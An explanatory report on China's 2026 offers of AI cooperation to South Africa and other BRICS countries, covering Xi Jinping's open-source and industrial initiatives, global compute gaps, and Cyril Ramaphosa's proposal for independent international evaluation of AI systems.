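# China's push for AI cooperation with South Africa and the Global South around the 2026 BRICS summit

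## What are BRICS and the Global South, and how did AI become part of China's diplomacy?

In the second week of September 2026, Chinese officials twice offered developing countries closer cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI). The first offer came at an open science conference in Shanghai, where Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at a state institute for scientific information, argued that open-source technology, shared datasets and training could bring AI within reach of poorer countries. South Africa was Country of Honour at the innovation forum that followed in Shanghai, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), a report from the South African government's news service. The second offer came in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September, at the yearly summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, where President Xi Jinping proposed a plan for AI cooperation among the members.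 Patel (2026) reported in *Ramaphosa Backs China's Brics AI plan, warns against risks* that South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, backed the plan and warned of the technology's risks.

### BRICS and how it decides

BRICS is named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The foreign ministers of the first four met in September 2006, and their leaders held a first summit in June 2009. *The BRICS at 20* (Chellaney, 2026) dates South Africa's entry to 2011, though some accounts give 2010, the year it was invited. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined on 1 January 2024 and Indonesia on 6 January 2025, bringing the membership to eleven by the count in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. Saudi Arabia's membership is uncertain because, although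 the country works with the group on trade, payments and energy, the asset manager Franklin Templeton describes its government as still "considering" the invitation. Including Saudi Arabia, the members have about 3.8 billion people, nearly half of humanity, and, on Jiang's figures, some 28 percent of world output.

BRICS also has partner countries, which take part in its activities without full membership. Its leaders invited thirteen countries to become partners in October 2024, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Forging a Multipolar World* (2025). By the following July, when the leaders signed BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), there were ten partners: Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. Indonesia had become a full member, and Algeria and Turkey, which were also among the original thirteen, were no longer on the list.

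The group has no headquarters or secretariat, so the member holding the chair sets the agenda and drafts the texts. The chair passes to another member each January. India held it for the fourth time in 2026 and, according to News On AIR's *India to host 18th BRICS Summit on Sept 12 & 13* (2026), organised more than 350 meetings in over 25 cities. China takes over in January 2027, less than four months after Xi made his proposals.

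However, BRICS works by consensus, so any member can hold up a joint text, whoever drafts it. In May 2026, ministers meeting in New Delhi failed to agree on one because of the war in the Middle East, and India had to issue a statement in its own name as chair, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute at the National University of Singapore. Iran and the UAE are both members, and Iran had been firing dozens of missiles and drones a day at the UAE, according to the MIT Center for International Studies. AI divides the members far less bitterly, but a Chinese proposal on it still becomes BRICS policy only if India and all the other members accept the wording.

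Even then, a government that ignores a BRICS declaration breaks no law, because the group has no founding treaty and parliaments do not ratify its declarations. The leaders also tend to qualify their commitments. When they called in Rio for global governance of AI, they added that it should proceed "in accordance with sovereign laws". Such a text matters politically because it records a common position that diplomats can quote later, for instance at the United Nations, and that a member would find awkward to disown.

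### The Global South, with China in it

"Global South" is an even looser term. It covers the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, but no organisation keeps a membership list. The term is not strictly geographical, since India and China are north of the equator and Australia, which is not included, is south of it. Governments use it mostly to assert a common interest against the richer states that have long dominated international institutions.

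Chinese officials consider China part of the Global South. They call it the largest developing country and point to a history of foreign domination that it shares with former colonies. The claim has some support on income, since *Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, still classes China as a middle-income country. The claim is much harder to sustain in AI, because the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) shows that most of the leading listed AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China.

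Membership is useful to Chinese diplomats because it lets them speak for the countries that lack AI, even though China is one of the two that have most of it. Jiang's study, for example, treats all BRICS countries, including China, as latecomers to a contest over rules that the rich democracies are winning. It cites the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments launched in May 2023, and the influence of European Union law on companies elsewhere. The complaint about rule-making is fair for Ethiopia or South Africa but less so for China, which published a national AI strategy in 2017, a year before India and seven before South Africa, according to Jiang's own table.

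China also competes with India to speak for the Global South. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) points out that Indian governments have sought this role for years, using India's G20 presidency in 2023 and an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

### What the offers are made of

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data and stores them as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Customers of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send each request to computers that the supplier controls. "Open source" strictly means more than open weights. The World Bank reserves the term for models that usually also come with their underlying code and broader rights to modify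 them. The models of DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, are only open-weight by that definition. Chinese officials often call such models open source anyway, as do some American companies when they market their own.

A downloaded model can't run without compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Training is a large upfront cost, while running a model costs money each time someone uses it. The World Bank reported that one advanced chip from the American company Nvidia cost $30,000 to $40,000, and that Amazon charged $98 an hour to rent a machine with an earlier Nvidia chip.

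Diplomats use "capacity building" to mean the training, equipment and institutions that let a country develop and use a technology itself. The term can cover anything from a two-week seminar to a national laboratory, so a promise of capacity building means little without specific figures.

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to choose, run and regulate AI systems without depending on a foreign supplier or government. Ramaphosa drew on this idea when he asked in New Delhi for investment in "sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies (Xinhua, *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework*, 2026). *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung et al., 2026) defines it more narrowly as a national strategy to control the technology through domestic infrastructure and data, citing India's $1.2 billion programme for computing power and Brazil's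 $4 billion AI plan as examples. Under either definition, sovereignty is a matter of degree. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it without the developer's permission, but the chips in those servers still come from a handful of foreign firms.

### The gap in figures

Chinese officials begin their case for cooperation with how unevenly AI is spread across the world. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026), an article the state news agency published during Shanghai's AI conference in July, cited a World Bank report and a survey by an African industry association as evidence. The underlying numbers support this point. Those below come from the World Bank's chapter on compute and describe mid-2025.

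| Share of world total (percent) | United States | China | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| Economic output | 27 | 17 | 2 |
| Data-centre capacity (co-location) | nearly 40 | 7 | 1 |
| Power of the 500 top supercomputers | about 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Secure internet servers | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Co-location centres are buildings whose owners rent out space and power to other companies, so this measure leaves out the sites that firms like Google build for themselves. The World Bank also thinks the supercomputer figure for China is probably too low. High-income countries held 77 percent of the data-centre capacity, and low-income countries held less than 0.1 percent.

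Estimates of the share of world data centre capacity held by Africa as a whole differ slightly. *Africa's data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a share of 0.6 percent, with 360 megawatts in operation, according to the Africa Data Centres Association, the industry body that Xinhua cited. The article also gives a world total of 5.5 gigawatts, which is inconsistent with that share because 360 megawatts would be more than 6 percent of it. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa's digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* gives a share of one percent and about 500 megawatts, but its world total of 122 gigawatts would make the share nearer 0.4 percent. The totals are therefore unreliable, but all three sources put the share at one percent or less, for a continent with nearly a fifth of the world's people. The association does not expect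 the share to rise even if every announced project goes ahead, because construction elsewhere is so fast.

South Africa is better placed than most of its neighbours. It has 55 data centres and is the continent's largest data-centre market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all built there, so a Chinese AI supplier in Johannesburg is competing with established American companies. American investment is also prominent across Africa. According to Aykut and colleagues, foreign investors and African firms investing across borders announced about $33 billion of data-centre projects on the continent between 2016 and September 2025. North American companies accounted for $13 billion of this, and companies from East Asia and the Pacific, including China, accounted for $4 billion.

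AI models are about as concentrated in a few countries as machines are. Developers in the United States made 50 percent of the models in the research group Epoch AI's database, and developers in China made 24 percent, according to the World Bank's May 2026 breakdown. Among "frontier" models, the shares were 71.3 and 4.7 percent. A model counts as frontier if, on release, it ranked among the ten that had used the most compute up to then. The category therefore measures size rather than quality, and it excludes good Chinese models that used too little compute to rank in the top ten.

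An AI model's origin matters to its users because the model learns from the data its makers have. More than 60 percent of the datasets on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, are in English, while Africans speak over 2,000 languages. In tests that the World Bank cites, large language models scored on average about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French.

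Few governments could close the gap by building everything themselves. Five American companies expected to spend $775 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, while South Africa's whole economy was worth $427 billion in 2025. The World Bank advises most developing countries to start by adapting existing systems to local needs, and it names Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, among the open models they could build on. A government such as South Africa's would then have to choose whose models to adapt and whose computers to run them on.

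### From the 2023 initiative to August 2026

China's national AI plan of July 2017 focused on domestic research, products and industry. AI became a regular subject of Chinese diplomacy in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for international rules. He announced it in Beijing at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The G7 had launched its Hiroshima AI Process five months earlier.

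The Chinese government needed more than principles to make much progress with countries short of technology. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems of the time and gave foreign officials a Chinese product to talk about. The World Bank took DeepSeek's work as evidence that developers could substantially cut the cost of training advanced models, and saw its openness as an opportunity for countries with few resources. That April Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should cooperate widely on AI and help the Global South build its technical capacity.

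On 6 July 2025, in Rio de Janeiro, the BRICS leaders signed a separate statement on the global governance of AI, as D'Auria reported on the Brazilian chair's website. At the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai later that month, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI cooperation.

India hosted the next large gathering, the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, where representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. That text and the joint statement that BRICS leaders adopted on 12 September are both called the New Delhi Declaration, but the February one belongs to a separate series of AI summits unrelated to BRICS.

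The organization Li had proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), opened in Shanghai in July 2026 with South Africa among its founding members, according to Bizcommunity's *SA, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit*. India was using its year as BRICS chair to press its own claim to speak for the Global South. In August it secured a joint declaration, the Chennai Consensus, which included a commitment to collaborative research on emerging technologies among developing countries. Chatham House reads the declaration as part of that effort.

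## What did China offer in Shanghai and New Delhi in September 2026?

China made its September offer in three speeches. A research director gave the first in Shanghai, and President Xi gave the other two at the BRICS summit in New Delhi. They made about a dozen proposals, ranging from an invitation to share experience to an offer of help with building smart factories. Only one, a trade forum, had a date.

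### A research director's talk in Shanghai

Li Xiuquan spoke at a parallel session of the High-Level Conference on International Cooperation in Open Science, held just before the three-day Pujian Innovation Forum. He heads a research centre on key fields of science and technology at the state-run Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. SAnews, the South African government's news agency, reported on the talk on 11 September, the day before the BRICS summit opened.

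Most of what Li described was already in place. He said Chinese research teams had released leading models that were efficient, used comparatively little energy and were open to the rest of the world. He called open innovation one of the four principles behind China's approach to AI. He also said about 30,000 datasets were publicly available to AI institutions and government agencies. The report carried by allAfrica does not break these down by language, subject or licence, all of which a team would need to know to train a model in isiZulu, for example.

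On exchanges, Li said Chinese teams had run programmes with United Nations institutions and partner countries to build AI skills, and further programmes under the Belt and Road Initiative. He said China had also published an AI innovation action plan for Belt and Road countries and a three-year programme on AI, human resources and scientific capacity for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The ASEAN programme was the only one for which he gave a duration, and it does not cover Africa.

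On safeguards, Li said that security and development had to advance together. He cited China's own governance rules, principles for responsible AI, ethical guidelines and interim regulations on generative AI services. The interim regulations, in force since August 2023, bind companies that serve the public in mainland China, so they do little to protect someone who uses a Chinese model in Durban. Li advised other governments to write measures industry by industry. He also wanted developing countries to help shape international rules on AI instead of passively receiving the technology.

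SAnews opened its story by saying that "China is seeking deeper cooperation with South Africa", but one talk is thin support for that claim. As the director of a research centre, Li can describe government policy but cannot commit a ministry's money, and SAnews reported no signed agreement, funding amount or South African partner institution. Li's only direct request was that the participating countries deepen exchanges and share practical experience. He was probably not speaking only for himself, however, since Xi raised the same themes of open models, training and a voice in governance within days.

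### Xi's speech of 12 September

Xi's proposals carry far more weight than Li's because Xi is China's head of state. On 12 September, at the summit's first session, he called on BRICS countries to be pioneers in four fields: innovation, peace, exchange between civilisations and the reform of global governance. As part of innovation, he urged members to cooperate more closely on AI and encourage open-source development, and he invited them to take part in WAICO, the new body in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS world's most influential platform for emerging markets cooperation* (2026). He also proposed a new programme, which Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) calls the "Brics Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation".

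The full Chinese text of Xi's speech, *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第一阶段会议的讲话（全文）* (2026), contains two passages that Xinhua's English report omits. In the first, Xi said that China was building international centres for cooperation on AI applications, aimed at BRICS countries among others. In the second, he attacked "decoupling" and the "small yard, high fence", a phrase that American officials have used for tight export controls on a narrow range of sensitive technology, and said neither would stop BRICS countries from developing. The second passage came straight after the industrial initiative, which he had linked to closer cooperation on supply chains, so the initiative is partly a response to American restrictions on what China can buy and sell.

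Xi had already promised the application centres in July, as part of a five-year package that also included 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago (2026). China was to develop the centres with six groupings, including BRICS and the African Union, and South Africa belongs to both. At a meeting of BRICS industry ministers in Jaipur on 6 August, Wang Weiming, chief engineer at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, listed a similarly named body, the China–BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Centre, among the platforms that members had already set up, according to Yicai's *第十届金砖国家工业部长会议在印度斋浦尔召开* (2026). Xi did not explain whether the application centre for BRICS would be a separate institution or an extension of that one. The Jaipur ministers approved working documents on solar power, small firms and start-ups, but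 none specifically on AI.

"New industrialisation" is a Chinese economic planning term for raising the quality of industry with digital technology, rather than just expanding it. China's domestic programme, which the industry ministry described a month after the summit, is the clearest guide to what the AI version involves. According to China National Radio's *工信部：推动“人工智能+制造”赋能新型工业化* (2026), the ministry treats manufacturing as the main field for applying AI. It has backed 18 pilot zones and set up a national investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or more than $8 billion. It has also brought together more than 5,000 companies at nearly 30 events to match AI suppliers with factories. On 15 October the ministry published a catalogue of over 1,000 uses of AI in 20 branches of industry, including steel, petrochemicals and cars.

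Even with that money, progress in China has been uneven. Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said that nearly half of the AI applications had not got beyond the pilot stage. The catalogue sorts uses by maturity so that firms can copy what already works and stop duplicating failed projects. It could help a South African steelmaker or car plant, and sharing it would cost little. But the ministry's account concerned Chinese industry and did not mention BRICS, and Xi's proposal in New Delhi came with no fund or list of projects. He said only that China was willing to work with all parties on research and applications.

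The economic case for starting with factories is reasonable. Zhao (2026), in *人工智能将成为金砖经济合作的新增长引擎*, a commentary for the state magazine China Today, argued that AI produces large economic gains only once people use it in production, whether in a factory, on a farm or in a hospital. BRICS countries have plenty of such places, but their factories differ greatly in how automated they are, so a system that works in Shandong may need a lot of new equipment to work elsewhere.

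### The five initiatives of 13 September

Xi spoke again the next day, at what Hindustan Times called the summit's outreach session, to which the host also invites countries from outside the group. He addressed much of this speech to the Global South and called for faster work on a global framework for governing AI. But he described each of his five initiatives as being for BRICS countries, and did not say whether the partner countries could join.

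Only the open-source and inclusive AI initiative concerns AI directly. Under it, China would establish a BRICS open-source community, support cooperation in developing and applying large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and hold AI seminars and training courses. The stated aim is an "open ecosystem". *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), the official English version, does not specify which models the community would offer or how many people the courses would train.

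The trade and investment initiative has little to do with AI. Xi proposed a partnership of special economic zones, where governments attract investors with lower taxes or lighter rules. The partners would coordinate their policies and set up an "intelligent portal", presumably a shared website for investors. China will also host a BRICS Forum on Trade in Services in 2027.

Under the digital industry initiative, China would push for a cloud platform, training in digital skills, technical exchanges and what the English text calls "industrial alignment". The Chinese phrase, 产业对接, is closer to putting businesses in touch with each other. The cloud platform could matter a great deal for AI if it rented out computing power, which most members lack. Xi did not say that it would, and the activities he listed would suit a platform for connecting companies just as well as a data centre.

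The intelligent manufacturing initiative overlaps with the previous day's proposal on new industrialisation. China offered to help other members build smart factories, where connected machines and software run much of the production, and to develop standards jointly. Some of that software would be AI, though Xi did not mention it here. The standards could matter for longer than any single factory because they help determine whose equipment will be compatible later.

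In his last initiative, Xi proposed an alliance to train engineers jointly and to have BRICS countries recognise one another's competency standards, which would make it easier for an engineer who qualified in Pretoria to work in São Paulo. Also under this initiative, China would launch an exchange programme for young people in science and technology. Neither part is specifically about AI, but countries need engineers to adapt and run their own AI models.

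Xi's wording was firmer for some promises than for others. He said China "will hold" the trade forum and "will launch" the youth exchange, but that it "will push for" the cloud platform, "stands ready to assist" with factories and "proposes" the engineers' alliance and the partnership of economic zones. This is partly because some of the offers depend on other governments. China can run a training course or a conference without anyone's consent, but South African engineering qualifications will gain recognition in Brazil only if Brazilian authorities agree.

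Xi said in the speech that in five years China's Global Development Initiative had carried out more than 2,000 projects and trained over 200,000 people, benefiting more than 120 countries. Those figures cover all kinds of development work and do not show the size of the AI programme.

### A community or a zone?

In the official English text of Xi's speech, China will be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community". The Chinese text, *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第二阶段会议的讲话（全文）* (2026), uses 开源专区 rather than 社区, the usual word for a community. A 专区 is an area set apart for some purpose, which can be a physical district or a section of a website, so "open-source zone" is the closer translation. Some foreign journalists chose it, as in Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026). Ilyukhin (2026), in *КНР возглавит в БРИКС работу по созданию зоны технологий ИИ*,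 written for a Russian state news site, used both "zone" and a word that means roughly "platform".

The verbs also differ slightly. The Chinese 率先建设 means something like "take the lead in building", which makes China more clearly responsible for the work than "a pioneer in establishing" does.

The first possibility is that the English is right. Xinhua regularly uses "open-source community" for ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models. ModelScope also has a physical workspace in Hangzhou, where 249 people run one-person businesses, nearly all of them in AI, according to People's Daily Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026). A BRICS community of this type would need a website with a lot of storage, rules on who may upload, staff to maintain it and perhaps a building. It would also need developers from Brazil, India or South Africa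 to contribute their own models and data, which China can encourage but not guarantee.

A zone could be much smaller. At a minimum, Alibaba or another company could add a BRICS page to its existing site and fill it with Chinese models, which might take a few weeks. At the other extreme, China could build a separate hosting service with its own servers, or a technology park. The Chinese text fits any of these. It also fits an arrangement in which China chooses what goes in and the other members only download from it, whereas "community" suggests that they would help run it.

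Under either translation, Xi made no commitment on computing power, licence terms, languages or the release of any particular model. Anyone with an adequate internet connection can already download the best-known Chinese open-weight models, so a BRICS catalogue of them would add very little. The initiative would be worth more if it paid for things a download does not include, such as server time or adapting a model to African languages.

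The supply of models is also uncertain. On the day of the speech, *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Chinese government was considering restrictions on the country's own models. If the government stopped companies from releasing their strongest models, the BRICS community would have to use older or weaker ones.

### October to December 2026

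The Chinese government does not appear to have taken any public step to set up the community by early December. No ministry or company had come forward to host it, and there was no launch date or budget. In mid-November the Brazilian technology site Canaltech still described the community as something China wanted to create, in an article that the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform republished in English as *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*. Less than three months had passed since the speech, and officials may well be saving the launch for China's year as chair, when it would attract more attention.

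Xi has said little about China's 2027 BRICS chairmanship. He told the other leaders that China would host the nineteenth summit and open a third "golden decade" of BRICS cooperation, and he announced the forum on trade in services. Farhana Paruk, a specialist on China–Africa relations in Cape Town, told the state news agency Xinhua that she expected more dialogues on AI governance, shared sites for testing technology, funds for start-ups and common standards for the digital economy (*China's 2027 BRICS chairmanship to further deepen cooperation, says expert*, 2026). Paruk is an independent analyst, and this was her forecast rather than a Chinese programme. She still saw significant room for structured cooperation on AI governance, standards and skills, which suggests that she did not think BRICS had much of it yet.

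The table lists the proposals in the order Li and Xi made them. "None" means the speaker gave no such detail in September.

| Offer | Who made it | Who would act | Budget | Date | Host or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper exchanges and sharing of experience | Li, research-centre director | Participating countries | None | None | None |
| Participation in WAICO | Xi, 12 September | BRICS governments | None | None | WAICO, in Shanghai |
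| AI application cooperation centres | Xi, 12 September, repeating a July pledge | China, with partners | None | None; the July pledge covered five years | BRICS; five other groupings in July |
| AI for new industrialisation | Xi, 12 September | China and "all parties" | None | None | BRICS countries, no institution |
| BRICS AI open-source community or zone | Xi, 13 September | China | None | None | BRICS countries, no host |
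| Language-model cooperation, AI seminars and courses | Xi, 13 September | China | None | None | None |
| Special economic zone partnership and portal | Xi, 13 September | All members | None | None | BRICS countries, no zones |
| Forum on Trade in Services | Xi, 13 September | China | None | 2027 | China, no city |
| Digital cloud platform and skills training | Xi, 13 September | China, with members | None | None | BRICS countries, no operator |
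| Smart factories and standards | Xi, 13 September | China, with members | None | None | BRICS countries, no companies |
| Engineers' training alliance | Xi, 13 September | All members | None | None | BRICS countries, no universities |
| Youth exchange in science and technology | Xi, 13 September | China | None | None | BRICS countries, no institution |

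## How did South Africa respond, and what does it want?

Ramaphosa addressed the BRICS summit on Sunday 13 September, at the same outreach session as Xi. South African news outlets reported that he supported China's plan for AI, but the text of the speech published by his office does not mention the plan. It instead contains a South African proposal for an international body to evaluate AI systems, which would put AI companies under much closer scrutiny than anything Xi suggested.

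### Did Ramaphosa back China's plan?

Ramaphosa probably did endorse the Chinese proposal, in general terms. *SA President backs China’s proposal for BRICS AI ecosystem*, from Channel Africa, the international service of the public broadcaster SABC, reports him as saying that South Africa supports it. But this is the journalist's paraphrase, and the only direct quotation is about evaluation. Patel also reported the endorsement. Xinhua drew on the SABC's report but left the endorsement out, though it had good reason to publicise it.

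Ramaphosa most likely added his support for a BRICS AI "ecosystem" as he spoke. He departed from the prepared text at least once. *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa* calls for companies to report serious incidents, but Channel Africa also quotes him as saying that "there have been serious incidents already", which is not in the text. His staff may also have finished the speech before they knew what Xi would propose that day. Channel Africa reported only support for the idea, with no South African money, staff or data behind it.

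### Why he wants outside checks

Ramaphosa began with what AI could do for medicine, education and farming. He then listed dangers that AI developers have described, including cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, mass surveillance and systems that people can no longer control. Ramaphosa agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, that AI companies should face external checks, audits and "government authority". He compared this with the oversight of aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banks.

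*SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the government's news agency, SAnews, softened "government authority" to government "oversight". The original wording is stronger because an authority can usually order a company to stop, while an overseer may only be able to watch and report.

Ramaphosa wanted regulation to advance as fast as AI technology, which leaves open whether governments should speed up or companies should slow down. He did not go as far as several AI executives, who were calling at the time for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, according to a Daily Maverick report carried by allAfrica.

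The executives' warnings may be self-serving, since large companies can benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But a government with few testers of its own has little else to rely on. This is a good argument for the body Ramaphosa proposed, because its staff could check the companies' statements themselves.

His proposal for an institution also goes further than his position a year earlier. At the 2025 BRICS summit in Rio, he welcomed a set of high-level AI principles endorsed by the United Nations, according to SAnews' *Call for inclusive multilateralism*.

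### What the proposal would require

Ramaphosa called on BRICS to create an international mechanism for "independent scientific evaluation". To support it, he proposed principles of human control, compulsory incident reports, safeguards that get stronger as AI becomes more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. His proposal was two sentences long and did not name a host, budget or timetable.

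"Evaluation" could mean two different jobs. A panel of scientists could review published research and summarise it for governments, which is roughly the task of the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in 2025. Or staff could test the models directly, for example by having one try to break into a practice network and recording how far it got. Ramaphosa's comparison with aircraft and medicines suggests he means testing, since regulators examine those products before companies may sell them. A review panel needs little more than a small office and a travel budget, while a testing body needs chips, engineers, specialists in biology and computer security, and access to the models.

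Testers could most easily get access to the open-weight models that China is offering, because they could download them. With a closed model, they can pay for the ordinary service, but they see only how the model behaves with the company's protections on. Deeper testing requires the developer's cooperation. Most leading closed models are American, and BRICS has no authority over American companies. But its members together are a large market, and they could refuse to buy models for public services unless the developer had allowed tests.

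The testing body's independence would be harder to secure. China has by far the most advanced AI industry in BRICS, so the body would spend much of its time testing Chinese products. If every government had to approve each test result before publication, as they do with joint BRICS texts, the body would have trouble reporting that a Chinese, Indian or Emirati model was unsafe. It would need a fixed budget and the right to publish without permission, and Ramaphosa mentioned neither.

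The principles of "meaningful human control" would have to define control. The phrase is familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, where the question is how much a person must know and decide before a machine fires. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps by themselves. An official who approves 500 of an agent's actions in an hour is formally in charge but can't have checked them. A useful rule would specify which actions need approval, how much time and information the person must have, and who can shut the system down. Ramaphosa did not say whether he meant the principles to cover military systems, on which BRICS governments would be much less likely to agree.

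Compulsory reporting of incidents would need national laws, since BRICS declarations are not binding. Each law would have to define a serious incident, set a deadline and specify whether the developer, the business using the system, or both must report. South Africa's data protection law is a partial model. It requires organisations to tell a regulator when an outsider may have obtained personal information, but it would not cover an AI system that damaged a power company's network without accessing personal data. Airlines learn from each other's crashes because investigators publish the causes, but that reporting system depends on a treaty and decades of practice.

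Safeguards that rise with capability depend on tests of what a model can do. Several leading AI companies already have policies to tighten security or limit use when there is evidence that a model has a more dangerous ability. Such policies are difficult to apply to open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can retrain it to remove its protections, and the developer can't take it back. Past a certain level of danger, the only reliable safeguard is to keep the weights private. South Africa could then end up asking China to withhold models that China had offered to share.

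The last element is money for sovereign AI capacity in developing economies. Ramaphosa wanted this investment to be "simultaneous" with the safeguards. If the money came later, poorer countries could end up accepting strict rules for technology they still could not afford to build. He did not say who would pay. One candidate is the Shanghai-based New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded. Ramaphosa supported the bank's gradual expansion and further talks on a new investment platform and a guarantee scheme, but he did not connect any of these with AI.

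### How it differs from China's offer

Xi's initiatives mostly concern the supply of AI, and none includes outside testing or a duty to report accidents. Xi and Ramaphosa both propose building up developing countries' own abilities, but Xi's version relies heavily on Chinese technology and training, while Ramaphosa spoke of sovereign capacity.

They could still work together. If China builds its open-source community for BRICS, an evaluation body could test each model in it and publish the results alongside the download. It could also check how well the models handle languages such as isiZulu and Amharic, which Chinese developers have little reason to test thoroughly. This testing would be fairly cheap and would not require cooperation from American companies. South African officials would learn something useful about software they might soon be running, but the testing would do little about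 the most powerful closed systems, the main subject of Ramaphosa's warnings.

### Who could run it

The simplest arrangement would be a network of existing institutes. Ramaphosa praised two BRICS projects in the same speech, the Vaccine Research and Development Centre and a plan to link telescopes and their data. The vaccine centre connects national laboratories and has no single large site. BRICS leaders agreed at their 2018 Johannesburg summit to create it, and members launched it online in March 2022. If an AI evaluation body took as long, it would open in about 2030, when today's models would be long out of date.

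National science academies could provide some of the experts. The Indian National Science Academy's *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026) shows that the academies already work together on AI. They are concerned with AI for sustainable development and with the concentration of the technology in a few countries and firms. Academies are good at assembling scientists to write reports, so they would suit a review panel better than a testing laboratory.

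WAICO, to which South Africa already belongs, is another possible host. But it is based in China and was founded on China's initiative, so it would have trouble persuading outsiders that its assessments of Chinese models were independent. A United Nations body would have wider legitimacy but would need the consent of many more governments, including the United States.

### Did BRICS take it up?

It does not appear to have done so by early December. Ramaphosa's speech came too late to influence the New Delhi Declaration, though South African diplomats may have raised the idea during drafting. The leaders had adopted the declaration the day before the speech, after negotiations over differences between Iran and the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). The declaration does share some of his aims. webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts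 AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports that it calls for international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable.

The BRICS leaders' 2025 statement on AI also creates an obstacle. In it, they agreed that global governance should operate under national regulatory frameworks. A government could accept South Africa's proposal on those terms and still refuse to let foreign inspectors examine a domestic company.

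Members of the BRICS countries' parliaments met in New Delhi on 27 October and backed fair access to AI for the Global South, IANS reported in *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Their support helps the investment part of Ramaphosa's proposal. Access is also the easier part to agree on, because every government in the group wants more AI and few want outsiders to inspect it.

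Ramaphosa told journalists after the summit that what "really stood out" was the members' commitment to a multilateral system that no single country dominates, according to SAnews' *BRICS Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). He did not present the proposal as the summit's main result. He added that he looked forward to the next summit, in China. The Chinese government will control that summit's agenda, so the proposal's chances in 2027 depend largely on whether South African officials can interest Beijing in it.

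### The bilateral track: Nzimande in Shanghai

While the president was proposing checks on AI, his science ministry was building direct ties with China. In July, Blade Nzimande, the Minister of Science, Technology and Innovation, went to Shanghai for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, where he and his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun, discussed working together in a range of strategic sectors. People's Daily Online's *South Africa, China strengthen AI and scientific cooperation* (2026) called South Africa's renewed support for WAICO a key outcome of the meeting.

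That is a modest result, as South Africa was already a founding member. The article mentions no signed agreement, joint project or sum of money. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and would have had good reason to announce a deal, so the ministers most likely did not sign one.

Founding membership of WAICO is the most formal link made in 2026. Nzimande promised to help get the organisation running, which could give South African officials some influence over its early rules and priorities. People's Daily Online did not report what South Africa would pay, how many people it would send, or any benefit reserved for founders.

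Nzimande returned to Shanghai in September for the Pujian Innovation Forum with a delegation of scientists, researchers, innovators and senior officials, according to allAfrica. South Africa was Country of Honour, a ceremonial status that brought publicity and a good chance to meet Chinese institutes and companies. However, allAfrica's report, written just before the forum opened, mentioned no agreement or funding.

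| Event in 2026 | Formal result | Money reported | Discussed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nzimande–Yin meeting, July | None reported | None | Cooperation in science, technology and AI |
| WAICO, July | Founding membership | None | South African help in getting it running |
| Pujian forum, September | Country of Honour status | None | Wider exchanges |

### What South Africa has to build on

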